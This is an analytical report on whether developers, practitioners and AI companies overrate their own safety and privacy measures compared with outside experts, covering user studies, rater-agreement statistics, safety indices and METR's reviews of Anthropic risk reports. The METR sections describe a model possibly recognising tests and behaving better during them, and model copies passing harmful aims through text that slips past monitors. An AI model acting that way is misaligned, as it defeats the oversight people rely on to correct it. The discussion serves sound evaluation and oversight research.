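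| Study | Security with AI help | Confidence with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Lower | Higher |
| Asare and colleagues | No significant difference | Higher on the harder problem |
| Mousavi and colleagues | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The main evidence that AI help makes developers overconfident is therefore the study by Perry and colleagues. The three studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why they disagree. Perry and colleagues compared separate groups, while in the other two studies each person worked both with and without AI and so had some basis for comparison. The studies also used different tools, and even the newest, the version of Copilot in the 2026 study, ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Developers' confidence in code from today's much stronger assistants could be more or less justified.

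But the developers in the 2026 study were just as likely to call their code secure when they had written it without AI. This suggests that developers can overrate their own work even without AI.

### Why usefulness ratings can't stand in for confidence

The experts clearly preferred plans from the LLM version of Privy to those from the other version (a coefficient of 1.76), but Lee and colleagues do not report separate confidence figures that would show whether its users were also more confident in their plans. The closest measure they report is how useful practitioners found each version for planning mitigations.

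On that question the coefficient was −1.38 (*p* = 0.101), so ratings for the LLM version tended to be lower, with about a quarter of the odds of exceeding any given point on the scale. The coefficients for the tool's four other design goals were also negative but closer to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The question was about the tool, so we can't conclude from the answers that practitioners didn't notice their plans were better. A person can find a tool unhelpful and still trust the plan they made with it. P7, who used the LLM version, said of the mitigation ideas, "I don't think I took so much help from Privy." Someone who feels that way might give the tool a low rating because they think the good ideas were their own.

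Expectations could also have lowered the usefulness ratings. Some practitioners had expected the LLM version to do more of the mitigation work, but it only asked questions. People with a plain worksheet had no reason to expect suggestions, so they may have been easier to please. A tool can also be useful by lowering people's confidence in a weak plan.

The study is also too small to show that practitioners thought the two versions equally useful, although chance could plausibly explain the difference in ratings (*p* = 0.101). A 95% interval calculated from the coefficient and the *p*-value runs from roughly −3.0 to 0.3. This corresponds to the LLM version having between about a twentieth and 1.3 times the other version's odds of a higher rating.

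The ratings of how easy the tool was to use are also inconclusive. On a scale of 0 to 100, the LLM version averaged 76.0 and the worksheet 75.6, but with 12 people in each group and scores this varied, the real difference could be about 14 points in either direction.

The experts' average ratings for the two sets of plans differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, even if practitioners had felt a difference that large, a simple comparison of two groups of 12 in a study of this size would have been statistically significant only about 40% of the time. To claim that the versions were equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

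### Confidence and quality in team workshops

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, June 2026) measured both confidence and rated quality in ten workshops, where 54 people worked in teams. Six workshops were on a chatbot companion and four were on an AI system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. The teams listed possible benefits and risks and proposed mitigations. Half the teams had an AI tool that could offer hints, group ideas and find real incidents.

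Afterwards, participants rated how confident they would feel "in carrying out a risk impact assessment" if they were responsible for the system. Outside raters, whom Govers and colleagues recruited online and describe as experts, judged how likely each mitigation was to address its risk. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and these are the estimated averages:

| Product | AI help | Participants' confidence | Rated effectiveness of mitigations |
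|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | Yes | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| Chatbot companion | No | 3.03 | 3.40 |
| Kidney allocation | Yes | 1.77 | 3.85 |
| Kidney allocation | No | 2.00 | 3.68 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI were more confident and their mitigations got higher ratings. For kidney allocation, AI help raised the ratings slightly, but teams with AI were a little less confident. That difference in confidence could be due to chance.

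The larger contrast is between the products. People who worked on kidney allocation were much less confident than those who worked on the chatbot, but the raters thought the kidney allocation mitigations were, if anything, slightly more effective. Govers and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the raters may have applied different standards to the two products.

The confidence question also wasn't about the mitigations the team had just proposed. A participant could think the team's ideas were excellent and still not want to be responsible for a system that affects who gets a kidney. Only two kidney workshops used AI and only two didn't, so one unusually strong or nervous team could have shifted the averages. The quality scores were opinions about written proposals, so the workshops didn't test whether the mitigations would work.

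### Higher ratings that nobody else checked

In *RiskLens* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and Huang asked 21 graduate students and researchers who were familiar with AI to rate their own work before and after using the tool of the same name. The tool matches a new AI product with past incidents that might be relevant, and suggests possible scenarios and mitigations. Each participant drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, explored the tool's suggestions, and could then revise the diagram.

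Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness, feasibility, rigour and confidence, and nobody's confidence fell. Tang and colleagues did not adjust for running 11 statistical tests. With a strict correction, the increases in confidence and overall quality would still be significant, but some others, such as those in clarity and feasibility, would not.

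Only the participants rated their plans, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so the plans may have improved as much as the participants thought, or less, or not at all. The researchers also had an AI model compare the tool's recommended incidents with those from a simpler method, and checked a sample of the AI model's choices themselves, but this tested the recommendations rather than the plans.

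The study also had no group that revised its plans without the tool. People who have just spent time improving something have reason to think the second version is better, and they usually hope the researchers' tool has helped. One participant, P8, said that seeing evidence from incidents "made my decision feel more defensible". That may well reflect better reasoning, but a decision can feel more defensible without being more accurate. If experts had rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which, Tang and colleagues could have compared participants' sense of improvement with the experts' ratings.

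### From finished code to a plan on paper

The coding studies make it more plausible that the Privy practitioners overrated their plans. Like those practitioners, the freelancers were judging protective work they had just done, and were confident about most of it. Their work was easier to check, because published guidance describes most of the protections they missed, while there is no comparable checklist for whether a recording notice will stop a manager from misusing a meeting summary. If developers misjudge their work when clear standards exist, they may do no better without them.

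But the freelancers' connection worked, and a working program can easily feel safe even when it isn't. The planners had only a page of ideas and had seen nothing work, which might have made them more cautious. They could also treat their plan as a first draft, whereas the freelancers were rating a finished solution.

The 2026 coding study also used an all-or-nothing standard, under which a single missing check made code insecure. That makes some sense for code, because an attacker may need only one gap. But a privacy measure can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, so the same standard would make almost any privacy plan look overrated.

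For these reasons, the share of freelancers' answers that claimed security (70%) can't be used to correct the share of risks for which practitioners in the Privy study rated their strategies effective (78%). The freelancers' mistakes also don't show that the privacy experts' scores were accurate, because the code reviewers could point to a missing line, while the experts had to predict how people would behave.

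The comparison is closest for technical measures. P4's access policies would eventually become settings and code, and a tester could log in as an employee who shouldn't have access and try to open a recording. A developer could be wrong about whether that attempt would fail, much as the freelancers were wrong about their connections. Testing P3's visible notice would require observing how people behave in real meetings, and a developer's record on secure code is very little evidence of whether they can predict that behavior.

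## Whether experts agree with one another and predict what works

In the Privy paper, Lee and colleagues suggest building a "ground truth benchmark" to measure how closely AI-generated privacy assessments match those of experts. Such a benchmark would treat the experts' assessments as correct by definition.

That would be a mistake if experts disagree so much that a plan's score depends mainly on who rates it, or if they agree but are wrong, perhaps because they all learned from the same guidance. Researchers can measure agreement from the ratings alone, but to measure accuracy they also need to know how the plans turned out.

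### Two ways to measure agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' scores for the same item match. In this invented example, three raters score four mitigation plans from 1 to 6. The bottom row shows the sum of each plan's ranks, where each rater's lowest-scored plan ranks 1 and the highest ranks 4.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
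| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Total of ranks | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 7.5 |

Kendall's W measures whether raters put the plans in the same order. If they had nothing in common, every plan would tend to get a similar total. If they all chose the same order, the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12. W compares the spread of the real totals, in squared distances from their average, with the largest spread possible:

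W = actual spread / largest possible spread = 41 / 45 = 0.91

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the plans and how much from the raters:

ICC = plan variance / (plan variance + rater variance + remaining variance) = 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.94 + 0.22) = 0.55

Rater variance reflects how harsh or generous each rater is overall. The remaining variance reflects disagreements about particular plans, such as rater 3's preference for plan C over plan D. Some versions of the ICC leave out rater variance, which would raise the figure here to 0.87.

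W is much higher than 0.55 because it does not reflect how harshly each rater scores. Rater 1 scores the plans two points higher than rater 3 on average. If a score of 4 or more counts as "effective", rater 1 rates three plans effective and rater 3 only one. The rating gap is a difference in the level of scores, so experts could have a high W and still disagree about how many plans are effective.

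A given value of W is also weaker evidence of agreement when there are fewer raters. If people ranked plans at random, W would average 1 divided by the number of raters, which is 0.2 for five raters and 0.5 for two.

W and the ICC don't measure accuracy. All three raters put plan A last, but if it turned out to be the only plan that worked, neither value would change.

### Agreement in two recent studies

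In the brainstorming study by Govers and colleagues, five people scored each benefit, risk and mitigation that the teams proposed. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 and was 0.71 overall. With five raters, a W of 0.71 means that the average correlation between two raters' rankings was about 0.64, which is fairly strong agreement.

It is less clear that this was agreement among experts. Govers and colleagues recruited a pool of 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They chose people who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering, and replaced anyone who failed attention or comprehension checks. They did not require experience in assessing risks or allocating kidneys, one of the teams' two topics. The overall figure also covers ratings of qualities such as novelty and plausibility,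 so raters may have agreed more or less than this about whether mitigations would work.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement between two experts who rated study plans written by AI models. Each plan was for a study that would use public genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The models wrote 21 plans, 12 of them with an add-on package of medical research tools and instructions. Both experts rated every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing how the models had produced it.

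The ICC for overall quality was −0.15. An ICC can fall below zero when the plans differ very little and the raters disagree about which are better, and a small negative value is usually best read as roughly zero. The two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average. Plans made with the package averaged 5.50 and plans made without it averaged 5.11. Because this 0.39-point difference is smaller than the experts' average disagreement, Yao and colleagues treat the package's apparent benefit as a lead for further research. They work for the company behind the package, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefit.

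A difference of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale is not large, though. The experts would differ by that much on average if they were one point apart on 14 plans and gave the other seven identical scores. They seem to have agreed that most plans were fairly good but disagreed about which were best, the reverse of the invented example. The ICC is also imprecise with only 21 plans and two raters, and by a rough calculation its true value could be as high as 0.3.

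### Agreement among the Privy experts

Lee and colleagues don't give a W or an ICC for their 13 experts. Twenty of the 24 reports had only two raters, and the other four had three. The statistical model adjusted for how harshly each expert rated, but that adjustment doesn't measure how closely two experts agreed about the same plan.

The published averages suggest some agreement. The experts rated the LLM plans about one point higher for effectiveness without knowing which plans those were, and that difference accounts for roughly 12% of the variance in their scores. If the difference wasn't due to chance, the ICC for a single rating was probably at least 0.1. It could have been much higher, since plans from the same version must also have differed in quality.

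Averaging several ratings makes a score more reliable, and a standard formula gives the improvement:

reliability of the average = (number of raters × ICC) / (1 + (number of raters − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC for one rating were 0.3, the average of two ratings would have a reliability of 0.46, and reaching 0.8 would take about ten raters. Two experts' scores are therefore a weak basis for telling a practitioner like P3 that they misjudged a particular plan.

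The panel's overall average (3.86) is more dependable, because each of the 13 experts supplied only four of the 52 reviews. Even if the experts' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.8, which would be large on this scale, that variation would give the overall average a standard error of only about 0.2. Poor agreement would make it hard to tell which practitioners were overconfident, but it probably wouldn't explain why the experts' scores were lukewarm overall.

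### A survey about 27 measures for general-purpose AI

A larger survey gives some idea of how experts view mitigations when they aren't judging their own plans. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked specialists about models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. They invited 303 people in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and discrimination. Of these, 76 completed the survey in August 2024, and another 29 started but didn't finish.

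The experts rated 27 measures that a model's developer could take. For each one, they said how far they agreed that it would "effectively reduce" four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They answered on a five-point scale, or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

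Three measures did best on both questions. The percentages below are the lowest and highest shares of experts who agreed, across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before a model's release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before a model's release | 62–87% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put independent audits in their top ten. Less popular measures included identity checks on customers, "unlearning" techniques that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. These three also had the most "not feasible" answers, though no more than 9% for any of them. The experts had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in mind, so their views on technical measures may have changed since.

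These experts were much more positive about mitigations than the Privy panel, but Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that the law required each measure, the developer carried it out well, and a competent regulator supervised it. The Privy experts read a few lines written by a non-specialist and had no such assurance. The survey is mild evidence that specialists don't dismiss mitigations in general, and that much of their doubt may be about execution. Several respondents expressed this doubt about risk assessments before release, warning that a company's own assessors might lean towards releasing the model.

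A high percentage for one measure also doesn't mean that the experts would rank all 27 in a similar order. Individual experts may not have been entirely consistent either. Some measures, such as giving vetted researchers access to a model, did better in the separate ratings than in the top-ten lists. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts may value these measures less as part of a package, but also accept that answers to such a complex survey may have been inconsistent.

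The survey can't show whether developers and outsiders disagree. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and the published breakdown is by field of expertise, not by employer.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey, did compare experts' views by employer. It asked 51 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 safety practices. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among people at those companies, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

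Insiders were the most favourable, as the rating gap would suggest. But the question was what companies should do, and someone can support a practice without thinking it will reduce risk much. The statistical test also treated 2,285 ratings from 51 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences on any single practice.

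### Agreement in a panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They didn't ask which mitigations work, but they recommend a separate study of that. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the panel's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

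Saeri and colleagues came closest to asking about mitigations when they had experts imagine two futures, one with no additional measures and one in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years was 21.5% in the first future and about 12% in the second. The experts expected mitigation to help, but Saeri and colleagues described the futures only briefly and acknowledge that people may have pictured different policies.

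The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that contrast comes from the rule. The median can only be 5 if at least half of the experts chose 5, so those ratings were already close to the 60% requirement. A median of 3 needs far fewer experts to choose 3. Still, experts may well find it easier to agree about extreme cases, and most of the Privy plans were not extreme. Experts would be expected to differ about a plan with an average near 4 out of 6.

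Experts in a Delphi study see the panel's answers, so their agreement at the end also differs from agreement between people who rated separately. They can correct a misunderstanding or learn from someone's argument, but they can also move towards the majority view, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

Saeri and colleagues are cautious about how accurate their panel's judgments are. The panel consisted of risk specialists rather than people with a record of good forecasts, and they cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than top forecasters did. If privacy experts also tend to expect the worst, they could be rating mitigation plans too low. But that research is about rare disasters, and predicting the effect of a recording notice in a meeting is a very different task.

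### When experts' intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists looked for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition tends to be accurate when a situation offers reliable clues about what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often work in such conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't, yet they can feel just as sure of their judgments.

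A privacy expert who reviews a plan for a meeting assistant gets little feedback of this kind. The expert may never hear whether the company added the recording notice. Even if it did, a manager could still misuse the meeting summaries without the affected employees finding out, so nobody would complain.

Even when incidents come to light, it takes a long time to learn from them whether a mitigation works. Suppose a company discovers an average of two cases of misuse a year without the notice and one a year with it. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with no cases is about 14% without the notice and 37% with it. A year with no cases is therefore only weak evidence that the notice has any effect, even though it halves misuse in this example.

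Feedback is much quicker for P4's access policies, since a tester can find out within minutes whether they keep the wrong employees out. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Readers could therefore reasonably trust an expert's rating of the access policies more than their rating of the notice.

Experts can reason from experiments, such as those on whether people read privacy notices, instead of relying on intuition. They probably know that research better than most developers do. The Novo Nordisk grant reviewers, whose low scores were generally accurate, were also judging written proposals, but they were predicting publications and citations, which researchers see all the time.

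Poor feedback is no reason to prefer the developers' ratings either. A developer may learn sooner than an outside expert that a feature has failed, but some misuse is hidden from both.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the risk analyst Roger Cooke described a method he had developed for testing experts to find out whose judgment to trust. An analyst asks each expert about the quantity of interest and also asks test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

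For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate, a 5% chance that it is above the high one, and an even chance that it is on either side of the middle one. The analyst then gives each expert a weight:

weight = accuracy score × information score

The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't get a large weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts whose accuracy score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

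Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, giving a range and a middle estimate for each. All ten true values fall inside the first expert's ranges, five above the middle estimates and five below, so the first expert's accuracy score is about 0.55. Six true values fall outside the second expert's ranges, three above and three below, and the other four split evenly around the middle estimates, so the second expert's score is about 0.002. The combined forecast would come almost entirely from the first expert, even if the second expert's ranges were much narrower.

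Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 expert panels in a 2017 paper. They weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions and checked the forecasts on the rest. This usually worked better than counting all experts equally. Some researchers had doubted that it would, because earlier comparisons often used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

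Nobody could score the Privy ratings this way, because an answer like "slightly agree" that a plan is effective never turns out to be true or false. The experts would have to estimate something countable, such as the percentage of users who would correct their audience after seeing P8's sample of contacts. Test questions could come from similar features that companies have already launched and measured, if the companies would share the results.

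The test questions would also have to resemble the forecasts that matter. But job titles don't affect the scoring, so a developer who gave accurate, fairly narrow ranges would get more weight than a privacy specialist who didn't.

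## Whether the gap also appears between AI companies and outside assessors

The Privy result can't simply be extended to companies. The practitioners each gave only their own opinion, after 15 minutes of planning. A large AI company's published opinion of its own safety measures is the work of many people, some of them specialists, and the company knows that customers, regulators and courts may read it. Individual optimism could still affect what the company publishes, but advice from its lawyers could too.

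Outside assessors often give AI companies low grades. A low grade shows a rating gap only if the company has rated the same thing more highly, and companies aren't asked to rate themselves in the best-known rankings. The closest match to the Privy study is a series of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR largely agreed with the risk conclusions of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its main complaint was that Anthropic's evidence was often too weak to establish those conclusions.

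### Grades in the AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The experts used mostly public evidence on 37 indicators, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
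| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest area across the industry.

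Companies answered survey questions about practices such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing, but they weren't asked to grade themselves. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't show that Anthropic rates its work higher than outsiders do, since its own safety staff might have given it the same grade.

The letters can also make small differences look important. The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI missed a C+, its grade in the previous edition, by 0.02 points. If five experts graded each area, OpenAI would probably have kept its C+ if one of them had given it a B− instead of a C in a single area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experts agreed.

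The Future of Life Institute chose the indicators, though each expert decided how much weight to give them. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban could lose marks on information sharing even if its safety measures were excellent. The institute openly wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

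The experts also had to take official company reports as truthful, which helps any company that exaggerates. But they couldn't give credit for good work that a company keeps secret, such as spending on protecting models from theft. It is hard to guess which affected the grades more.

### Different scores for similar documents

A frontier safety framework is a company's public policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps.

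Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would have reached 51%, so the low scores partly reflect a standard nobody in the industry meets. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational.

The Future of Life Institute's experts also graded frameworks in 2026, using SaferAI's set of indicators and drawing on its evidence. Five companies appear in both:

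| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The companies rank in almost the same order, though this agreement means less because the graders shared evidence. The grades themselves are very different, since 34% would be a clear fail in most American classrooms and a B− is a respectable pass. All five companies published or updated frameworks before the 2026 grades, so some may have improved, but the graders probably also differed in how much they expected.

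An older exercise by LCFI, a research centre in Cambridge, measured companies against 42 policies set out by the British government. Anthropic scored 82% and Meta 48%. Neither the 82% nor the 34% would show whether Anthropic overrates itself unless Anthropic had scored itself on the same criteria.

Framework scores also depend on what a company is willing to promise in writing. California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "may consider" to "will", but Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for such tentative wording. They accept that a company with strong private practices could score below one with weaker practices and better documentation, but they think companies should document their practices publicly.

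Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a new model, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written frameworks, so this didn't count against xAI. They also checked whether a framework described a process, so a company could score well even if it set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything.

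Stelling and colleagues disclose a possible conflict of interest, as SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The scorers weren't necessarily biased, since G42's writers may have had similar criteria in mind.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would, acting on its own, commit sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR then rated the report's main claims on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

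METR could see far more than the graders of frameworks. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* explains, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It also published a similar table for a later report on automated research, and the verdicts in the two tables add up as follows:

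| METR's verdict | Sabotage report | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly agree | 5 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| Total claims | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | 8 | 3 |

METR was uncertain about only one sabotage claim, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognise some tests and behave better during them, which would make the results too reassuring. METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do unsupervised.

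The disagreements about specific safeguards are the closest equivalent to a Privy expert's rating. For example, Anthropic argued that copies of the model would struggle to spread harmful aims to one another because they communicate in plain text that people or software monitor. METR pointed out that text that looks harmless to a person can still change how a model behaves, and might affect the monitoring software in the same way. METR called this a minor problem. It also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, up from 10%.

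Private information sometimes removed METR's objections. Anthropic had used an AI to scan Claude's training exercises for any that reward seeking power, and METR at first saw a significant problem with how the report described this scan. Anthropic then shared more results and explained that people had checked the 4% of exercises on which the scan had failed, so METR downgraded the problem to minor. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections, but not its doubts about whether the model recognises tests.

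This is decent evidence that outsiders can be too harsh because they have too little information. But more access can also reveal new problems. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

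METR also considered that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and writes that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that record (METR, 2026). The Privy experts had no such record.

### Agreement with a conclusion but not with its evidence

The other report concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, especially research on AI. Anthropic called this risk very low. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 was automating a field of research.

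Most of Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy to be informative, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimous.

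Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. A table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could encourage people to understate what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and an answer option for chances below 1%.

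METR's two opinions would have been hard to express on the Privy questionnaire, because experts had only one effectiveness score to give. An expert might have thought a plan would probably work but found little reason to believe so in its few lines. That expert might reasonably have chosen "slightly disagree", and so might an expert who expected the plan to fail.

### Disagreement inside organisations

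Anthropic's staff were also less unanimous than its report suggested. Five of the 16 at first chose less reassuring answers. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had, on reflection, become more doubtful about the model's abilities. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. People may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey, especially when the company has contacted only those who gave worrying answers.

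A company's published rating can therefore be more confident than some of the people who work on the product. The same may be true in other companies. In a 2026 survey by Heimdal, 29% of US executives said AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of practitioners. This is only an indication, because Heimdal sells security products, and executives and practitioners may have had different risks in mind. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the people closest to the work were always the most optimistic.

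An older survey also suggests that executives overrate their own organisations. In 2021 the consultancy BCG surveyed executives at about 1,000 large organisations on responsible AI, meaning policies to keep AI fair, safe and accountable. It concluded that more than half of the organisations were less advanced than their executives believed. But BCG based its assessment on the executives' answers about specific practices, so it compared two kinds of self-report and did not check the practices itself. BCG also sells advice on responsible AI, which gives it a commercial reason to find that companies need help.

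### Public confidence and private doubt

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, included a case in which the company had overrated its own protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, recounts that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. It also raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made these changes itself, so a company can correct its own ratings, though it was slow to do so in this case.

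In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

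The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate but omitted that the true figure could easily be above 2.

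Someone who read only the public version would think Anthropic was more certain than it was, and might call the company overconfident. That impression would come from what Anthropic chose to publish, since its staff had recorded their doubts. Selective publication is therefore another explanation for gaps between companies and outside assessors, though it hardly applies to the Privy practitioners, who had no public to reassure.

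Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe many of them in general terms.

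METR's access was also limited. It spent 11 weeks on the November work and interviewed about 15 employees, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### Who chooses the reviewer

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models for the work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the two Opus 4.6 reviews. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so they would have been able to notice a veto, and it published plenty of criticism. Still, METR has said it wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information without letting them block a whole review.

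A favourable review is useful to a company, so one that expects criticism has less reason to invite a reviewer. In its report on a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic cited METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion that the model was well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research. Anthropic came first in both rankings, so METR's agreement with it is weak evidence of whether a reviewer would agree with xAI or Mistral.

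Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August report when thezvi published *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that it do so next time.

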